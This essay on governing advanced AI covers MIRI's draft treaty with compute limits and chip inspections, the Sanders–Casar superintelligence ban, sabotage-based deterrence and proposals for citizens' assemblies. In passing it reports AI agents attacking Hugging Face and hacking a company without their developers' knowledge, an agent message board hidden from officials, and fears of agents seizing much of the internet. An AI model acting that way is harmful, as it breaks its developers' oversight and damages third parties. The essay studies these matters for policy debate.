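The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which once planned to build the first safe superintelligence, now wants governments to stop anyone from building one. In November 2025 its technical governance team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with notes on every article. The body it describes would forbid dangerous work, send inspectors and order people to switch machines off. It would not develop or own any AI.

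That autumn, tens of thousands of people had signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely. Scher and colleagues wanted to describe what such a ban would involve. They think the ban might have to last for decades, because nobody knows how long it will take to learn to control a superintelligence.

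### What the draft agreement would forbid

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Governments could not wait to see whether a system met that definition, so the working rules are based on the number of calculations used in training.

| Type of training | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| New model, 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Inspectors must approve the run in writing, and developers may use only listed techniques |
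| New model, above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Existing model, more than 10^23 FLOP of further training | Banned |

The treaty would treat any work that exceeded these limits without permission as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer said it was for. The 10^24 limit is the same as MAGIC's. People could keep using existing models, partly because companies had already released the weights of many of them and could not take them back.

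The draft would also have governments ban research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on ways to train a model across many small sites, and on more efficient AI chips. Otherwise, as training methods became more efficient, inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues think may be impossible and would certainly be wrong. Nobody could fund, teach or publish the banned research. People could still research particular applications, such as diagnosing diseases.

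### How inspectors would check

Verification, or checking that others keep the agreement, would start with the chips and then move on to what people did with them.

1. **Find the chips.** Within 120 days, each government would have to locate every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Officials could use sales records, satellite pictures, electricity data and interviews with the technicians who build data centres.
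2. **Bring them under watch.** Owners would keep their chips but house them in declared facilities open to inspectors. Large data centres could stay where they were, while the owners of small clusters might have to move them and use them remotely.
3. **Track new chips from the factory.** This is feasible because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.
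4. **Check what the chips are doing.** Inspectors would compare the work an operator declared with the data centre's power use and network traffic, and rerun some of it. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables can make large training runs impractical. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to turn them off.
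5. **Keep in touch with researchers.** American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on forbidden topics and follow where they worked next. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential.
6. **Follow up suspicions.** Spies and whistleblowers would supply tips, and member countries would offer whistleblowers asylum. If the agreement's governing council called for an inspection, the country concerned would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in.

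Most of these methods have precedents in arms control. The International Atomic Energy Agency runs more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, and American inspectors once watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory. Scher and colleagues add that a precedent shows governments can agree to such a measure but doesn't show that it will work for AI.

### What they could miss

A secret project would need chips that inspectors had not found. The table gives Scher and colleagues' estimates of how long various hidden clusters would take to reach the limit. These estimates assume faster low-precision calculations than the earlier ones for MAGIC. The third column applies the same speeds to Our World in Data's estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

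| Hidden H100s | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to match GPT-6 Astra's training | How easy to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 3.5 months | Hard to hide |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3 years | Intelligence agencies could probably find it |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 30 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | 300 years | Quite difficult |

A government could therefore break the agreement with a cluster that nobody could reliably detect, but with today's methods that cluster would need decades to train a model like the leading ones of 2026. If a secret team made training 100 times more efficient, however, 1,000 chips could match Astra in less than four months. The agreement therefore depends heavily on the research ban, which is also the hardest part to check. Scher and colleagues admit that a few people with ordinary computers might be able to develop a new approach to AI.

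Some of the missing chips would be in larger clusters. The draft estimates that smugglers had already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Foreign inspectors would check military and intelligence data centres less strictly, because governments would probably refuse to join otherwise, but a government would be most likely to hide a project there.

Existing models have become a bigger problem since the draft came out. In August 2025 they seemed unable to help much in building superintelligence, so inspectors could focus on whether chips were being used to train new models. Scher and colleagues warned that if models learned to do AI research, inspectors would also have to check what people asked them to do, which might be impossible. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's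 models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-defined tasks, mostly because the company was using AI in its research. An agreement signed now would need inspectors to check how people use existing models, which its designers had hoped to avoid.

### Who would rule on a violation

An Executive Council, at first made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement. The two countries would appoint a director-general to run a technical body, and could dismiss them. The director-general could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Either country could veto the technical body's decisions.

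The council would also need both members' consent to order a challenge inspection of a suspected site, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. Baruch had tried to remove this kind of veto from the 1946 plan. Scher and colleagues get around it by having the two countries do their own spying and giving both of them everything the inspectors learn. If one caught the other cheating, it could respond without a vote, much as Henry Wallace had argued about the atomic veto. The council would then be mainly a place to share information and settle misunderstandings, and compliance would depend mostly on each great power's fear of the other.

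Other countries would have much less protection. The two council members could order inspections of them, tell them to give up hardware and call for sanctions. An inspector from either council member could refuse a medium-sized training run anywhere in the coalition. The council could amend the treaty without the other members' votes, though it might later admit more countries. The main reason to join would be that only members could buy AI chips or run large clusters of them.

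A member could leave on 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable all its large AI clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. The draft's notes cite North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions.

### Force against countries outside the agreement

If there were credible evidence that anyone was trying to build superintelligence, any member could take what the draft calls Protective Actions. Except in an emergency, members would first try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that they could sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb data centres. A country taking such action would have to publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, avoid civilian harm where practical, and take no territory. These rules would apply to attacks on members and non-members, including countries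 that had left.

Scher and colleagues base the use of force on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter. But the Charter recognises that right "if an armed attack occurs", and governments have long disagreed about how early they may act against a threat. Building a data centre is very different from an armed attack. Members would promise not to retaliate for a justified strike, but that promise would not bind a country outside the agreement. If that country had nuclear weapons, members would have to decide whether stopping one project was worth risking a nuclear war, so they would probably use force only against weaker countries.

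The draft is explicit about force on the theory that deterrence works better when everyone knows what to expect. Stating the rules also limits the use of force to some extent. The council could review a strike and find it unjustified, but it could hardly do so if the United States or China had ordered it, since either could withhold its consent.

### Threatened sabotage without a treaty

The threat of sabotage might also deter governments that had signed no agreement. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed this with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, now at Meta. They called it "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country tried to dominate the world with AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres.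 Each government would know this and hold back. The three men thought the leading powers were already more or less in this position.

Relying on the threat of attack is attractive because it doesn't require an international body or trust in a rival's promises. A government that fears domination already has a reason to act, and the US and Chinese governments both have large cyber forces. Katzke and Futerman saw a similar danger in a national race, but Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope the threat of attack will prevent the race.

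Nuclear deterrence works largely because a missile attack is unmistakable. A dangerous training run looks much like an ordinary one from outside, so governments would have to guess when a rival was getting too close to superintelligence. If several countries could each attack on their own judgement, the most alarmed one would decide for all of them, as in the unilateralist's curse. To avoid mistaken attacks, rivals would need much of what a treaty would provide, including rough agreement on what was forbidden and a way to check one another's compliance.

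Deterrence is also less effective against runaway AI than against conquest. A government can be deterred from a bid for power if it expects to lose more than it gains. But the company whose agents attacked Hugging Face did not know what those agents were doing, and nobody can deter a company from an accident it does not expect. Rivals might frighten a government into supervising its companies more closely, but they would have no way of knowing how good that supervision was.

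### The Sanders–Casar bill

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, starting in the United States. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill defines superintelligence as a system that either outperforms people in most kinds of intellectual work or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance, which would have included AGI.

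The ban on superintelligence would be permanent. The bill would also immediately pause work on any system trained with 10^25 FLOP or more until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written clear rules. A president could therefore prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or end it early by filling them with people who would write weak rules.

The department would have several ways to control companies, with advice from a board of independent experts. It could

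- grant or refuse the charter that a company would need to build or sell advanced AI;
- review plans before development and approve each system before its public release;
- watch for dangerous abilities throughout a system's life and supervise their removal;
- supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The sponsors compare these penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

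The bill would have a clearer basis of authority than the letter that took Anthropic's models offline in June, because its authority would come from Congress, whose members voters can remove. But the department would be part of the cabinet, and presidents can normally dismiss cabinet secretaries. Hastings-Woodhouse had tried to prevent that kind of control by giving her national project a bipartisan board with binding powers.

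Several employees of AI companies supported the bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thought superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". But the bill had little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress.

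### Would it outlaw existing AI?

The most disputed part of the bill would ban any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six. According to Reason, they include the ability to automate or greatly speed up AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds deceiving people, modifying its own functions, and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits, including for use inside a company.

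Reason points out that the sponsors' own press release described existing models as able to hack into computers and automate research. If that description is right, the ban would cover models that companies already have. The criminal penalties would apply to reckless as well as deliberate violations, so an engineer might not know whether an ordinary product was legal. The deception test is especially broad, because a model that can bluff at cards can deceive people.

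This criticism is largely correct about the bill's wording, but it does not show that the sponsors chose the wrong traits. OpenAI's agents hacked a real company in July, and it is reasonable to ask whether anyone should possess a system that does that. The sponsors could have said openly that they meant to outlaw some existing models and given companies time to comply. Instead, the bill pauses large systems until there are rules, yet apparently bans many of the same systems outright. Casar has said the bill would not pause all AI.

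MIRI's draft avoids most of this vagueness by setting a limit on calculations, although a harmless model might exceed it and a dangerous one might not. The traits listed in the bill are much closer to what people fear, but officials often can't establish whether a system has them until someone has built it. A workable law would probably use a compute limit to decide which systems need a licence, and then require tests of those systems for a few carefully defined abilities.

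In November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. He thought some Republicans might support it. The bill would target the ability most likely to lead to runaway AI. The original bill mentions the term once without defining it, and a definition would be hard to write now that AI helps with research at every leading company. Lawmakers would have to distinguish an engineer who uses AI to find bugs from a company that lets AI run its whole research programme, and many companies are somewhere in between.

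### Stopping alone

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who asked the Senate for an AI agency in 2023, would accept a temporary pause, perhaps for several years. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he opposed a permanent ban by only one country. MIRI's figures support part of his objection. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China also paused but nobody stopped other countries, the next developer might catch up within a couple of years.

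Six months could still be valuable if the government used them to negotiate, and China seems unlikely to accept a ban that the United States refused to impose on itself. The bill would require the new department and the State Department to seek international agreements, with export controls as part of the effort. If negotiations failed, the ban would still apply to American companies while foreign companies continued, and Congress would have to pass another law to lift it.

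### The case for giving AI companies no veto

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI made the general case for a halt in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the book's website, *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies "No"* warns governments against any plan that needs AI companies' consent. If Sam Altman tried to close OpenAI, they argue, the company and Microsoft would resist and might well replace him. If he succeeded, another developer would carry on. A company's leader therefore has little power to end the race, but could do a lot of harm if given a veto over other people's plans to end it.

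In 2022 Soares defended a small group acting without permission, but he and Yudkowsky now want governments to impose a coordinated halt. They would take advice from experts in chips, data centres and monitoring foreign powers, who know different things from the people who make models more capable. They also consider most heads of AI companies too dishonest to make deals with, though they admit they base this partly on impressions from private dealings.

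The events at OpenAI in 2023 support their view of how little one person can do, since the board could not even replace the chief executive for a full week. Their argument against giving companies a veto is also strong in principle, because regulators do not normally let companies decide whether the law applies to them. But it is a much weaker reason to keep companies out of the discussion. OpenAI learned about its agents' message board well before any official did, and inspectors would need the companies' staff to tell them what to look for, which governments can require without giving the companies a vote.

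By September 2026, Andrea Miotti, who had helped design MAGIC in 2023, was calling for an outright ban on superintelligence. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) argued that governments should act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot". Turchin and Denkenberger had thought that only a spectacular accident would win support for strong international control. If they were right about the politics, Miotti's demand may be premature, but waiting for the accident is dangerous because people might not recover from it. The attack on Hugging Face, a milder test of their view, led to inquiries, promises and several bills, but no government of a leading AI country banned anything.

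### Lost benefits and surveillance

A ban on superintelligence would also prevent whatever good a safe one could have done. Scher and colleagues try to limit this loss by letting people keep existing models and develop AI for particular uses, but they accept that the world would still lose some benefits. Whether that loss is worth accepting depends mostly on how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose that more capable AI would save a million lives a year, so that a 30-year ban would mean 30 million deaths that AI could have prevented. If superintelligence had a 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people, the expected loss without a ban would be 800 million lives. If the chance were 0.1%, the expected loss would be 8 million, and the ban would do more harm than good. The expected losses with and without a ban are equal when the chance is about 0.4%.

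These figures leave out future generations, and counting them would strengthen the case for a ban. They also assume that the ban would remove the danger completely, which overstates its value. A ban that a secret project was likely to evade would be worth much less, and might leave the most reckless government in the lead.

Hardly any private person owns 16 H100s, so the rules on chips would affect mostly companies and universities. The rules on research would intrude much further, because officials would follow scientists from job to job and punish people for teaching certain ideas. American law already treats some nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether that is constitutional. AI research is far more widespread than bomb design, so a similar rule would affect many more people.

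Scher and colleagues reply that the present course carries a greater risk of tyranny, because between one and ten people might control an obedient superintelligence. That is a good reason to prefer their agreement to an unregulated race, but a weaker reason to accept every power in the draft. Some of those powers, such as monitoring researchers who have left the field, could have tighter limits without making superintelligence much easier to build.

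### The United Nations in September 2026

World leaders discussed AI at length when the UN General Assembly opened in the week of 21 September. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, describes the week for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI. On the Monday, a UN-backed scientific panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling", and Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI. The next day the secretary-general, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing" of AI in his farewell address, and the presidents of France and Finland pressed for stronger controls.

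On the Wednesday, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council. They asked for international cooperation, common model-testing standards and better incident reporting. None of these would stop a company from building superintelligence, although common tests and honest reports would make a later ban easier to enforce. Yudkowsky and Soares, who wanted to restrain Altman's and Amodei's companies, would presumably be uneasy that governments were taking advice from the two men.

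The declaration is evidence that governments will support the principle of human control, but only about one in nine UN members joined it, and it creates no inspectors or limits. Aguirre welcomed the calls for restraint but said they were not enough. He wanted every country to license AI companies, hold their executives criminally liable for serious harm, shut unsafe companies out of its market and halt recursive self-improvement.

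The day before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. He told the General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" it, and that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". His refusal would be enough to stop MIRI's agreement, because the United States would hold one of the two seats on its council. China's president, Xi Jinping, made a state visit to Washington that week, and Sanders urged Trump to work with Xi on a ban. Casar said some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement.

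## A citizens' assembly to set the pace of AI development

MIRI's draft treaty would leave the pace of AI development largely to the American and Chinese governments. Without a treaty, AI companies mostly set the pace. In September 2026, Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, proposed that a global citizens' assembly set it instead. Its members would be ordinary people who represented humanity's diversity, and it would be independent of both AI companies and national governments.

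### How an assembly works

Organisers of a citizens' assembly choose its members by lot, a method called sortition. They usually invite thousands of randomly chosen households, then hold a second draw among those who accept, so that the members match the population in age, sex, education and region. Over several weekends or months, the members question experts and campaigners, discuss the evidence in small groups, and vote on recommendations. DemocracyNext, which promotes assemblies, wants members to look for common ground that a large majority can support. It cites an OECD count of almost 600 such exercises by 2021.

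In Denizen's *Citizen's Assemblies with Claudia Chwalisz*, DemocracyNext founder Claudia Chwalisz explains that members chosen by lottery cannot stand for re-election, so they have no campaign to fund and no reason to put off a decision until after the next vote. Few people drawn at random would own a large stake in an AI company either. But most people decline the invitation, which makes the selection less random. A second draw, from those who accept, can correct for age and education, but not easily for an unusual interest in politics.

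Assemblies usually only advise. In Ireland, 99 citizens and a chair recommended in 2017 that the law allow abortion. The government held a referendum the next year, and 66% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. The French Citizens' Convention for Climate had less success. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay in favour of assemblies, counts 149 proposals from the convention's 150 members. President Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but he immediately rejected three, and parliament weakened many others.

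### The calls to slow down on 12 September

Landemore and Tang were responding to an unusual agreement among rivals. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling on the industry to improve its models more slowly. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The other was the attack on Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents, no worse behaved but more capable, could take over much of the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

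He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that developers in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He was not asking anyone to stop training models. He thought an extra year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well. He had seen little point in the pause that others called for in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks.

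Sam Altman replied in a post within hours, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right."

Pressure had been building inside the companies. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, wanted the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee resigned days before the essay and accused industry leaders of "gambling with our lives".

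Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give evaluators access but did not commit to slowing down unilaterally. Eleven days later, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) sought to explain why the AI race would continue even though the people running it said they wanted it to slow.

### The race as a stag hunt

Landemore and Tang think the AI race is closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, which is how people often describe it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by breaking an agreement, whatever the others do, so promises are worth little unless somebody can punish cheats. The stag hunt comes from a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in which a group of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but then the stag escapes. Every hunter would prefer a share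 of the stag and goes after the hare only for fear that somebody else will.

In their version, the stag is AI developed slowly enough to make it safe, and the hare is the lead that a company or country can gain by racing. Companies face this choice with one another, and so do the United States and China. American companies and officials use the competition with China to excuse the race among companies, arguing that binding rules at home would let China win.

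Some invented numbers show how much trust a stag hunt needs. Suppose a company faces these payoffs:

| | All the others slow down | At least one other races |
|---|---|---|
| The company slows down | 4 | 0 |
| The company races | 3 | 3 |

If *p* is the chance that all the others will slow down, slowing down is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3. The company should slow down only if *p* is at least 75%. If it has five rivals who decide independently, and each will slow down with probability *r*, then *p* is *r*^5, so *r* must be at least about 94%. If *r* were 90%, the chance that all five would slow down would be only 59%, and the company would do better to race, even though all six companies would prefer to slow down together.

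Real companies watch one another and answer to the same governments, so their decisions would not be independent. As their decisions become more correlated, the requirement for each rival falls toward 75%.

Landemore and Tang conclude that the players need assurance more than coercion. They need a way to check what the others are doing and a witness whom everyone believes. Checking would make each company more confident in its rivals. It would also limit a company's losses from misplaced trust, because a company that learned early that a rival was racing could speed up again. If that raised the payoff for slowing down alone from 0 to 2, the company would need only a 50% chance that all the others would slow down. With five rivals, each would need to be about 87% likely to do so.

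Evaluators inside the companies could do some of the checking. But the companies hire these evaluators and set the risk limits they apply, so Landemore and Tang doubt that the evaluators' reports would reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. The assembly is meant to be a witness independent of the companies.

Even an independent assembly might have no way of knowing what was happening in a data centre. Chinese officials would be unlikely to believe a group of randomly chosen people who said an American company had slowed down, and would want their own inspectors, as in MIRI's draft. The assembly might be more useful for deciding what "slow enough" means, since no company or government is likely to accept a rival's definition.

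### Do the payoffs fit?

The argument depends on every player preferring a shared slowdown to its own lead. If racing while everyone else slowed down were worth 5 instead of 3, a company would do better by racing whatever the others did, and the stag hunt would become a prisoner's dilemma. A government that shares President Trump's view that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" will not see its lead as worth less than a shared slowdown.

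Whether a player prefers to race or slow down depends partly on how dangerous they think racing is. Suppose winning alone is worth 10 without a catastrophe and 0 with one. If the others slow down, racing is then worth more than joining them, which is worth 4, unless the chance of catastrophe is above 60%. Landemore and Tang's description fits someone who expects a race to ruin everyone, including the leader, but many officials and investors think the risk is far lower. One such player could be enough to make the slowdown fail for everyone else.

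In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) argued that a leading company has more power to pull others towards good safety practices. He called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He still wanted to slow down, but through legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. This matters because a law that binds everyone is the usual remedy for a prisoner's dilemma.

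Governments can also change the payoffs. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) reports that Trump threatened the companies with "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow AI development. On the scale in the table, any penalty above 1 for slowing down would make racing the better choice even if all the other companies slowed down. A fine of more than 3 for racing would make slowing down the better choice whatever the others did.

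The White House agreement of 29 September seemed to approve regular meetings among the companies about safety standards. Austin points out that the agreement left officials free to use antitrust law against any coordination they disliked, including a slowdown. So even companies that fully trusted one another might have had reason to keep racing.

### What companies did with public input

AI companies have asked the public for advice several times. In August 2026, Landemore reviewed these efforts, including an OpenAI programme she had advised, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*.

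| Exercise | Who took part | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's forum on harassment in virtual reality, 2022 | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries | Two forums on generative AI in 2023 and 2024, each with more than 1,000 people |
| OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI, 2023 | Ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to test ways of consulting the public | Nothing close to the scale that OpenAI's reach would allow, in Landemore's view |
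| Anthropic's public constitution, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | An experimental model, less biased in some areas than the standard one |
| Anthropic's AI interviews, 2025 | Nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries | In January 2026 a small internal team wrote Claude's new constitution |

An AI model's constitution is a document that sets out the values and rules its developer wants it to follow. Anthropic's 2023 experiment is good evidence that a company can train a model on principles the public has suggested. But when Anthropic rewrote the constitution it actually uses, it consulted a few outside experts and Claude, not the public. OpenAI later surveyed about 1,000 people on its rules for models and changed some of the rules.

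*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) presents the Democracy Levels, a scale for judging how far an organisation has handed decisions to a democratic process. These exercises would rank low on any such scale, because the companies chose the questions and could ignore the answers. Most of the questions were about how AI should behave, and none of the exercises let the public decide whether a company should train its next model.

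### Assemblies with official backing

Governments and campaigners have held assemblies too. In early 2024, while Belgium held the presidency of the Council of the European Union, it asked 60 randomly chosen citizens for their views on AI. Negotiators had already agreed on the main terms of the EU's AI Act in December 2023. The EU's own citizens' panels, which cover many subjects, have brought together about 2,000 people, according to *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*.

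The closest precedent for a worldwide assembly is a 2021 pilot on climate change, with 100 members chosen by lottery. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) cited it in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, when they first called for randomly chosen citizens to help govern AI. A permanent Global Citizens' Assembly followed in September 2024, with support from Brazil, Ireland and Vanuatu. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign that began publishing its plans in 2026, aims to bring this kind of deliberation into international talks.

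So far these assemblies have had little influence over AI. The March 2025 Tech Policy Press article *Could a global citizens' assembly rebalance the nationalist AI arms race?* supports the idea but concedes that there have been many experiments and little strategy for affecting a contest between great powers.

### Landemore's plan for a faster start

In her August essay, Landemore preferred a process lasting several years, with meetings in as many countries as possible, but thought there might not be time. She therefore proposed three stages:

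1. **A consultation through chatbots.** ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI each have about a billion monthly users. The companies would ask them what AI should do, what it should never do and who should govern it, and AI models would turn the answers into a draft within months.
2. **An online deliberation.** People would discuss the draft with one another in real time, with AI facilitators, and correct it.
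3. **Assemblies in person.** Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly that could approve, amend or replace the earlier texts. The United Nations would convene it.

The first stage could begin almost immediately, but it has the weakest claim to represent anybody. People who use chatbots are not a fair sample of humanity, and the models that summarised their answers might distort them. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 leading models with surveys from 88 countries and found that some models were more secular or more individualist than any society. Weinberg (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, adds that democratic institutions do not yet have the capacity to govern deliberation that relies on AI.

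Landemore accepts that the first draft would have limited legitimacy. She replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations kept and corrected them. Her argument holds only if the later stages take place. A company that already had a draft with millions of contributors might see little reason to pay for an assembly that could overturn it.

The August plan would have Amodei, Altman and Mark Zuckerberg organise the consultation because nobody else can reach so many people, but the September assembly is supposed to be independent of their companies. The two plans are compatible only if somebody else controls the questions, the raw answers and the money by the time the assembly meets.

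### Questions that suit an assembly

In *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, the blogger Xiyue (2026) separates several jobs that people tend to group together as AI governance. Assemblies are good at deciding what a society values and how much risk it will accept. They can also judge afterwards whether an institution acted properly. They are badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which takes speed, specialised knowledge and sometimes information that would be dangerous to share.

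Emergencies need both speed and public consent. Xiyue suggests that an assembly set limits on emergency action in advance and let officials act quickly within them. An assembly could not have interpreted the alert at OpenAI on 27 June in time, but months earlier it could have required staff to stop a run whenever they could not explain an alert. OpenAI's own 30-minute rule is a limit of this kind. An assembly could also have questioned the people who let the run continue.

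Setting the pace of AI development requires both value judgements and technical ones. Altman has said the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Austin objects that nobody elected Altman to make that trade. Engineers have no special knowledge of how many early cures would justify a given risk of disaster, so an assembly could reasonably decide how much risk to accept. Specialists should judge whether a particular model exceeds that limit.

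If an assembly capped the chance of escape at one in 10,000, specialists could not yet apply the rule. Hastings-Woodhouse's safety cases face the same problem. The assembly would do better to decide who bears the burden of proof. It could require a company to stop unless the company can show that its model is safe, or let the company continue unless somebody else can show that the model is dangerous. That choice would probably affect the pace of development more than any numerical limit.

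### A council of 100 to choose constitutions

Tech Policy Press's *Earning a social license for transformative AI* describes a national body with a narrower job. A representative council of 100 people would serve for two years, after a three-month briefing on how AI works and on the latest thinking about AI constitutions. The council would then select three constitutions, without writing any itself, from a pool that included drafts from the leading AI companies.

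Two years is much longer than most assemblies last, so members could learn the subject and see what happened to their earlier decisions. But they could only choose among documents that other people had written. Experts from government and industry would compile the training materials, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would probably help vet them. If the companies wrote most of the drafts and much of the training material, the council might approve what the companies already wanted.

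The council would also reduce the risk of runaway AI only slightly. A constitution describes how a model should behave, but the attack on Hugging Face suggests that training may not make the model follow it. The council would need a further power, such as blocking a model's release until testers had shown that it followed the chosen rules.

### Who would obey an assembly?

A global assembly would have no police and no control over data centres. Landemore compares its influence to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners still invoke although no court can enforce it. She acknowledges that governments violate it every day. Countries that refused to take part could also lose access to joint safety research and favourable arrangements for buying chips. That might worry a medium-sized country, but the United States controls much of the chip supply chain, so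 others could hardly threaten to shut it out.

If the AI race is a stag hunt, the assembly needs less enforcement power, because the players already want to slow down and only need to believe that the others will. If it is a prisoner's dilemma, players would break their promises even if they fully trusted the assembly to monitor them, so the assembly would depend on governments to turn its decisions into law.

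Public opinion might push politicians to act on an assembly's recommendations. Austin cites polls in which 63% of Americans favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction, and 86% would support independent safety standards even if these slowed AI down. An assembly could turn that general support into specific demands that politicians would find harder to ignore. But Ireland's assembly was only part of the reason voters changed the constitution. People on both sides had also campaigned for years. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that researchers have concentrated too much on sortition and deliberation, and should pay more attention to the lasting groups through which people act politically. An assembly of a hundred people disbands when its work is done, so it cannot organise a campaign or vote a government out.

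### The agenda, the experts and the time available

Whoever writes the assembly's question has considerable influence over its answer. An assembly asked how to slow AI safely will have a different discussion from one asked whether to slow it at all. The choice of experts is just as important, because most members will arrive knowing little about AI, and many of the people who know most about it have worked for AI companies.

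Organisers can reduce this influence by letting members change the question and call their own witnesses. They can also have opponents choose some of the experts, so that members hear from an Anthropic engineer, someone at MIRI who wants a ban, and someone who thinks both exaggerate the danger. Members would still need help judging technical disagreements, and the organisers would choose who helped them. Elected politicians have a similar problem with their advisers, but voters can at least remove the politicians.

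The French climate convention took about nine months. Amodei estimated that a group of agents might be able to take over much of the internet in 6 to 12 months, so an assembly that started when he published his essay might have reported too late. Landemore's chatbot consultation is meant to solve this problem, but it is less representative. Xiyue's approach is more convincing, because limits agreed in advance can take effect as soon as an emergency begins. These limits can also become outdated, so the assembly would have to meet regularly.

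### Citizens of closed states

If a lottery gave everyone on Earth an equal chance, an assembly of 100 would have about 17 members from China and four from the United States. Americans might well object to having so few seats when their companies build most of the leading models. Chinese members could not safely contradict their government, which might block the lottery there, put forward its own candidates, or question members when they came home.

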